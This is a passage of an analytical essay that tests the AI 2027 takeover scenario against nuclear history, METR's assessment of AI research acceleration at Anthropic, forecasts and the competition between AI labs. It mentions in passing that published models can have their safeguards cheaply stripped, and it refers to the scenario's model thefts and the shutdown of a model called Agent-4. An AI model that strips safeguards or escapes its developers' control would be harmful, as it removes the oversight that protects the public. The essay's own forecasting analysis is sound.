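Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio interception team, gave a different account, which appears in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. In it, Savitsky shouts that they will "blast them now", calms down, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface.

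The danger came after the submarine had surfaced, according to the account that the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, considers best supported. American aircraft flew 20–30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men on it with searchlights and fired past them. Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairs. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The torpedo order never reached the officer in charge of the weapon.

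Much of this second account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. The National Security Archive uses the recollections of four men to confirm the order, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but when he spoke about it in public in 1997, he described only what a captain might have done and left out his own part. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention any such incident on B-59, which may mean they were hiding it.

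Historians disagree about this evidence. An article from George Mason University treats the order to prepare the torpedo as fact and credits the peaceful ending to both luck and the leaders' caution. Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compares nine published accounts, finds many contradictions, and concludes that nobody deserves the title of the man who saved the world and that luck does not explain the outcome. The historian Sergey Radchenko, interviewed in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), points out that the Russian files declassified in 2022 contain nothing about Arkhipov, but adds that this proves nothing either way because a report from the submarine may still exist.

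Radchenko saw more danger on land. The Soviet force in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about, and its commander, Issa Pliev, might have used them against an invasion. In a later essay, *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), Radchenko judged that Pliev probably did not have the authority to use them, because the claim that he did rests on an unsigned order that Moscow never sent. On 22 October Moscow explicitly forbade Pliev to use any nuclear weapon.

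The crisis was still a near miss in which individual decisions counted. If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, he would have sent troops against weapons he knew nothing about. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike, and backed down. Radchenko thinks that Kennedy and Khrushchev were more careful because of their experience of the Second World War. Nobody can say how likely war was, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that even specialists' estimates shift with how the question is asked.

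But the outcomes of such a choice are unequal, because a nuclear war would have settled the future for everyone, while avoiding one left further decisions to make. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests, and over the following decades they built better warning systems and missiles that could survive an attack. A decisive moment that goes well may look afterwards like a brief crisis in a long rivalry. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* traces part of that rivalry back to the Soviet Sputnik launches of 1957, after which the United States sent missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey.

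### Where AI differs, and where it doesn't

Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent material and that computing power is only the closest substitute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that intelligence agencies can notice reactors and centrifuges crossing borders, but once a company publishes a model, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. A monopoly on AI could therefore end within hours if someone stole the model or its developer published it.

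Companies are also developing AI, whereas governments developed the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Gibbons compares the companies' chief executives with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The comparison is a useful warning about concentrated power, but the harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people misuse it. The Trinity test proved to everyone who knew about it that atomic bombs worked, before anyone had used one in war. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI before anyone could say whether it would become dangerous, and there may never be a single event that settles the question. The case for fast takeoff also rests on AI systems designing their successors, and nuclear history has no example of this feedback because bombs don't design other bombs.

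Other parts of the comparison hold up well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, have warned governments about their own field, as Szilard did. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, which shows that a race can continue after the rival that prompted it is defeated. Secrecy is a danger in both cases. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he wants Congress to confirm the key officials of an AI project. Historical work reviewed by Hatz finds that secrecy damaged deliberation inside government and the trust needed for cooperation.

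In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) suspects that people choose the nuclear comparison partly because it is comforting. The arms race was dangerous, but governments managed it and the West won the Cold War. Knowing that ending makes it easy to treat each crisis as a test that people were going to pass.

### Three plots, not one

The discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project and the missile crisis happened years apart and involved mostly different people. Nobody in the Berlin laboratory that discovered fission decided to build a bomb, and completing the bomb did not settle what would happen in Cuba. *AI 2027* puts the AI counterparts of these events into a few months and largely into one company. That would be reasonable if AI progress were fast enough. At 100 times the speed, the 29 years from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction to the missile crisis would take three and a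 half months. Nuclear history can't show that AI will move that fast, so it isn't evidence for the compressed plot.

Nuclear history can support narrower claims. The discovery of fission is a precedent for a discovery that changes what everyone can do, but a poor one for a discovery that puts its finder in control. The Manhattan Project gives some support to the expectation that a government will take over AI, though it came after two years of neglect and the monopoly that followed lasted only four years. The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that a few people can come close to causing a global catastrophe even when neither leader wants a war. It happened 17 years after the first bomb, between two nuclear-armed governments, so it fits a world of rivals better than a world with one leading laboratory.

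## Whether AI progress is speeding up sharply

The compressed plot depends on AI improving much faster than it used to, and by late 2026 outsiders could partly check whether this was happening. Suppose an index of AI capability has risen by 15 points a year for several years. If progress is steady, the index keeps rising at about that rate. If progress is accelerating smoothly, the index might rise by 15 points one year, 25 the next and 45 the year after. If there is a jump, the index rises by 15 points in a single month and then goes back to rising by 15 a year.

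A jump and an acceleration look alike at first. The year that contains the jump shows a rise of about 29 points, as if the pace had nearly doubled, and it takes later data to tell whether the old rate has returned. Steady growth can also be very fast. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, the length of software task that AI can reliably do alone used to double about every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), and more recently has doubled every four months (eightfold growth a year).

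### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

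METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

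For a while, Anthropic's scores could reasonably be read as a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 8 points higher than the model Anthropic had released two months earlier, a gain that took about six months on the old trend. Anthropic's estimate of the new growth rate depended heavily on where it placed the change. Growth was 1.9 times the old rate if the change came with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it came with the next model, Opus 4.6. One unusually good model could easily produce an estimate that shifts this much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could still support this reading, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

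METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

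Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. But METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might leave a reader less certain.

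### What a doubled pace requires of researchers

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require making researchers more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive they would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

An AI model's capability depends on how much computing power its developer uses to train it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If better algorithms used to account for half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to account for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

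Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same. Doubling output then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra ends up with a figure of about ten, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

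The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because the square-root relation between labour and research output is an assumption. If labour counted for two thirds of output rather than half, tripling output would take about five times as much labour instead of nine times as much. Under a wide range of assumptions, though, Anthropic can't hire fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so AI has to become steadily more useful just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

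### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI research its AI does. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers now let Claude do jobs that nobody would otherwise have found time for, such as 800 fixes that one engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

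Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work may be too high. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI let them produce four times as much as they would without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's experiment with software developers found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considers that result too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

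Claude's progress has been most striking where someone else sets the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the best model made the code three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

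Claude's judgement has improved less. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful next step and asked its models what they would do instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

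Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research is automated. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude study how people carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but by August Claude led about 26% of it, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task while people supervised.

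How soon this share might approach 100% depends on the curve used. A straight line from February to August reaches 100% around February 2028. Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of automated to remaining work would grow by the same factor over equal periods. That ratio grew about 35-fold in the six months to August, and another 35-fold increase would put the share at about 92% by February 2027. Both curves are based on only two data points, and Claude did the rating.

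### How *AI 2027* has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared the project's own scenario figures for 2025 with what happened. As of February 2026, progress across their measures averaged roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

The results varied widely between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 104% of the predicted pace on one version of the scenario's curve and 66% on another, which the project had originally published with an error.

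At 65% of the predicted pace, everything in the scenario takes about one and a half times as long. January 2027 was 21 months after the scenario came out, so that month's events would happen after 32 months, in December 2027, and the events of December 2027 would happen in mid-2029. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the average to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the group put the range at 70–90%.

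In November, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

| When | What the AI Futures Project compared with the scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Progress on many measures during 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
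| July 2026 | The same, with more data | About 75% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | How much AI speeds up AI progress now | Five months ahead |

These results are compatible because the first two measure the distance covered since April 2025 and the third measures one cause of the present speed. A project that starts slowly and then accelerates can be behind on distance but ahead on speed. The November figure also covers only Anthropic, while the benchmarks and revenue figures cover all the leading companies. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo had already assessed AI's effect on research in February and found it behind schedule. Part of the change since then is probably a real increase, and part comes from the switch from their own estimates to METR's.

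### A forecast that missed

The August 2026 model from the *AI 2027* forecasters gave several predictions for when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. For the simplest version, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that the company would reach this point when AI made programmers 20 times as fast. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the same calculation gives the first half of 2029.

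Less than three months later, the project estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress. Kokotajlo's version of its full model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was probably wrong and began looking for the reason. Such a surprising estimate can also be a reason to doubt the measurement. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely if it were real as if it were not to reach even odds. But the model did not capture everything its makers believed, and it had very little data from 2026.

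The November forecasts give dates for a superhuman AI researcher, the second of the four milestones in the original takeoff forecast. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Several simple methods give similar dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
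| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the five methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. The last date becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because runs that fit November alone tend to have AI improving faster than it did.

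Davidson, whose model of a software intelligence explosion appeared earlier, thinks the evidence supports an early date more strongly than an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI adds research labour, more labour adds research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had believed, but they are weaker evidence about the second. AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running out of computing power for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic views, but computing power could still become a limit later. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, and finding those would require more chips.

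### Jumps in other technologies

The history of technology offers a rough base rate for sudden jumps in progress. AI Impacts searched nearly 40 trends, such as ship size and the speed of transatlantic messages, for events that advanced a trend in one step by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. It found ten, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, the atomic bomb in 1945, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

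About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That share overstates how often ordinary technologies jump, because AI Impacts looked for trends that it suspected of jumping. Even the study's category of smaller jumps started at ten years of progress at the earlier rate, whereas Mythos Preview gained about four months on the earlier trend. A gain of two years would not have counted, though it could matter a great deal in a race between companies a few months apart. So jumps on the scale of the atomic bomb are rare, but the study is poor evidence about whether one laboratory could briefly get far ahead.

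### Reasons for doubt

Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power early, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. The piece appeared in September 2026, six weeks before METR's report. METR's figures do not refute its argument, because a pace that doubles once and then stays the same is not an explosion.

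METR measured only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues found that AI agents still did poorly at open-ended research. Narayanan accepts that such weaknesses may soon disappear, and bases his argument on software development instead. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all of their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects the same in AI research, where people would keep the work that is hard to define as a task. He also warns that researchers who all consult the same models may converge on the same ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances no faster.

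Revenue is a check that doesn't rely on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold throughout. If one company with revenue of 9 grows 3.5-fold every year and another with revenue of 1 grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company has accelerated.

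Wider groups of experts have been less certain about the pace of AI progress than the people who follow it most closely. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its panel of several hundred experts. On average they gave about a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to slow progress, in which it would remain a useful assistant. The answers predate METR's assessment by a year, so they don't take that evidence into account. Forecasters have also erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey about 2025 in which respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the result was 81%, but predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. People close to the subject were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher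 Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Which view the evidence favours

METR's estimate is evidence against steady growth, although the lowest of its alternative results, 1.1, is close to steady growth. The unreleased models fit a steep but smooth acceleration better than a single jump, as Christiano predicted. The size of the acceleration, and AI's part in it, support Kokotajlo's expectation that AI would start to speed up its own development before the economy had changed much. Neither finding involves a breakthrough on a particular day. The automation index rose over six months as people handed over one kind of task after another, which fits the view that gradual progress involves many small choices. The weak results on open-ended research are the best current support for Narayanan and Kapoor, but a better model could remove that support.

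The next year of measurements should make it clearer which of these views is right. If AI's contribution compounds, Anthropic's pace should rise well above twice the old rate. If the pace stays near twice the old rate, progress has become faster but steady, and companies have more time than the November forecasts allow. If it falls back towards the old rate, Mythos Preview and its successors were a temporary spurt. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

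## Whether one laboratory gains and keeps a lead

Faster progress leads to the events of *AI 2027* only if one company gets well ahead. In that scenario, its rivals are 3–9 months behind. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project saw several real companies "jockeying for the lead" and expected this to continue through 2027. Estimates of the gap between them depend on the measure used and on how differences in scores are converted into months.

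### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's data to list the released models that took the top place between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
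| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

The lead changed hands four times in under four months. The models' ranking is also uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5.5 Pro's score at 156 to 167 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 154 to 165. Anthropic's best generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 3.2 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap of about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace.

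Anthropic may still have been ahead. If its own version of the index is comparable, Mythos Preview's 8-point gain over Opus 4.6 would give it a score of about 163, roughly three months ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

By November, how the companies ranked depended on the test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by evaluators. Anthropic reported that its new Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 41.3% of the time, against about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the comparison left out GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI had by then.

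ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. According to results that Mowshowitz published in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Fable 5.2 scored 79%. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. That gain of about 30 points is more than three times the gap between the two companies' models on the standard setup.

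### China and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, while companies keep the weights of closed models private. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates of the open-closed gap, and Epoch AI also tracks the gap between the two countries. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks that have public questions with benchmarks that have secret ones.

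| Which models trail | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | General index (May 2026) | 4 |
| Open-weight | AISI's hacking tests (July 2026) | 4–7 |
| Open-weight | Furniture assembly from photos (September 2026) | About 7 |
| Open-weight | Index of hacking benchmarks (October 2026) | 6–7 |
| Open-weight | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Open-weight | Secret benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Chinese | General index (2023–2025) | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

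Each row measures something different, so these figures do not form a trend. AISI did find that the gap narrowed on its own tests, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The 4–7 month range comes from one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which matched a Claude model four months older on short hacking tasks and one seven months older on long simulated attacks. The difference between public and secret benchmarks may arise because developers train, deliberately or not, on questions they can see.

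Converting scores into months also involves a choice. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that models appear in steps, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier one exactly. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the general index. GPT-5 had scored less than that eight and a half months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored more five months earlier. Either figure is a defensible estimate of the lag, but scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves through all the models.

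Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. But GPT-5.5 Pro was about 5% ahead of Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's scale, and the leading companies took at least five months to make that 5% gain. Models separated by a small gap can also differ in an important ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

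### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later.

The conjecture is about the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. In a larger grid, each has one term for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, which makes over 3.6 million terms for a 10 × 10 grid. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof rules out any such shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications.

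In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) compares the two results. Anthropic's model proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as *n* raised to a power that grows with the cube root of log *n*. OpenAI's model proved the same with a fourth root, which is slightly weaker but still settles the conjecture. Aaronson also thought the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress a calculation assumed to be short, then use diagonalisation, a standard method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

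The release dates may make the race look closer, and the results more independent, than they were. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated its result to 6 November, so OpenAI had apparently held the proof for 17 days when Anthropic published. OpenAI's paper also credits one of its methods to a result Claude produced in October.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a pair of results similar to the pair on VP ≠ VNP. In late October, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. By Wednesday of that week, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also posted simpler versions of the proof. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Google joined the run of AI proofs in November.

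A rumour that one laboratory has succeeded can be enough to make a rival try the same thing. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Sam Altman admitted OpenAI began the work after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote. Once a laboratory knows that a current model can solve such a problem, it loses the main reason not to spend money on trying.

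### Multiple discovery

Duplicate discoveries were common long before AI. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that new ideas depend heavily on what a culture already knows, so once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will make the discovery, and often several people will.

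The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton argued that many discoveries that seem to have one discoverer would have had several if the others hadn't stopped when they read that someone had finished. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced in November 2026, might be one of these. Other companies may have been weeks or years away from a proof, and publication makes it hard to find out.

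Lists of duplicates can't show how common duplicates are, since nobody compiled them from a random sample of discoveries. Some pairs are also only loosely the same idea. Mathematicians work on publicly known problems, whereas a company that finds a better way to train AI may keep even the question secret. The proofs therefore support the claim that the leading models have similar abilities more strongly than the claim that other companies will soon repeat every breakthrough made inside one.

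Still, multiple discovery is a problem for scenarios in which one laboratory's breakthrough gives it control. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 20% chance per month of finding the same breakthrough. The chance that at least one finds it is then 49% within a month and 87% within three. Such a scenario works only if the first laboratory can gain control in those few months, as it could at OpenBrain's pace in *AI 2027*, or if the breakthrough is unusually hard to find.

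### What could widen a lead

The leading companies already use models they do not sell. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP came from an internal research version of Claude, and OpenAI has not named the internal model behind its own. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next one while its rivals work with weaker tools. Outside trackers would not see its lead growing until it released something.

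Computing power could also matter more once AI does the research. If research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, as Cotra assumes, a company with five times as many chips as its rival and the same number of researchers produces about 2.2 times as much. If the researchers are AI systems, the company can also run five times as many of them, so it produces five times as much. Export controls on chips would then limit the size of China's research workforce as well as its experiments.

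So far, using more computing power has given laboratories surprisingly short leads. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. xAI may have used nearly eight times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower than both other models. The computing figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but errors in the estimates would not easily explain an elevenfold difference. Moonshot probably didn't become 11 times more efficient by itself in half a year, which suggests that it got some of what it needed from others.

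### What could narrow it

One way to catch up is to train a model on the answers of a rival's model. This kind of distillation costs much less than discovering how to produce good answers, but it works only on models that outsiders can use. A company can protect itself by not releasing its best model, but it then loses the revenue that would pay for the next one. In the AI Futures Project's story of three competing companies, that lost revenue is the deciding factor.

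Theft has no such limit. In the same story, DeepCent begins 2027 more than six months behind, but after two thefts from OpenBrain and the shutdown of Agent-4, China is ahead by early November. But a thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, and still needs the chips to run it and the skill to improve it.

Researchers who change employers also bring some knowledge of which experiments failed, even if they take no files. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Published methods spread even faster, as O'Donnell and Kintali's quick simplifications showed. If AI did most of the research, there would be fewer people to hire away and less reason to publish, which would favour the leader. But better AI hackers could make theft easier.

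### Months or points

How the gap changes depends on who speeds up and when. Suppose a leader is 5 points ahead of its rival on an index that rises 15 points a year, which puts the rival four months behind. The table shows the gap after one year in four cases.

| What happens | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 5 | 4 |
| Both double their pace at once | 5 | 2 |
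| The rival doubles its pace four months after the leader | 10 | 4 |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 20 | 8 |

If AI tools that everyone can buy cause the acceleration, the outcome should resemble the second row. If companies automate their research with their own models, each starting when it reaches the same level of ability, the outcome should resemble the third row. The rival then never falls further behind in time, but the leader's advantage in ability doubles. Only the last row, where the rival falls another six months behind every year, leads towards the single dominant laboratory of *AI 2027*.

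METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic and a 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers together, which is weak evidence for the last row. If Anthropic kept up the first pace for a year and a rival that started level kept up the second, Anthropic would end about three months ahead. But METR's doubts about how far to trust Anthropic's benchmark scores apply here too.

Outsiders can't distinguish these cases by looking only at released models, because release dates depend on sales plans and safety testing as well as ability. METR's assessment covered one company. Evaluators would need the same kind of access at OpenAI and Google, and would have to test all three companies' best internal models on the same tasks at about the same time, then repeat the tests several months later.

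## Whether single events decide how history goes

Even if one laboratory did build up a long lead, the plot of *AI 2027* would still depend on one committee vote changing the course of everything after it. Historians have argued for most of a century about whether single events ever have that much influence.

### Road accidents and tides

In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor compared wars to road accidents. There would be no car crashes if nobody had invented the car, but a court that wants to know why two cars collided asks about drink, speed and brakes. Taylor accepted that wars have deep causes, but he thought those causes make war possible without explaining why a particular war broke out. He blamed the war of 1939 largely on diplomatic blunders. Most historians think he took Hitler's intentions far too lightly, but his general point doesn't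 depend on his account of 1939.

Niall Ferguson defended the study of counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise, in the essay collection *Virtual History* (1997). Anyone who says that an event mattered is also saying that things would have gone differently without it, so historians rely on counterfactuals whether they admit it or not. To limit speculation, Ferguson allows only alternatives that people at the time demonstrably considered. British neutrality in August 1914 qualifies because the cabinet disagreed about intervention until the last days and two ministers resigned over it.

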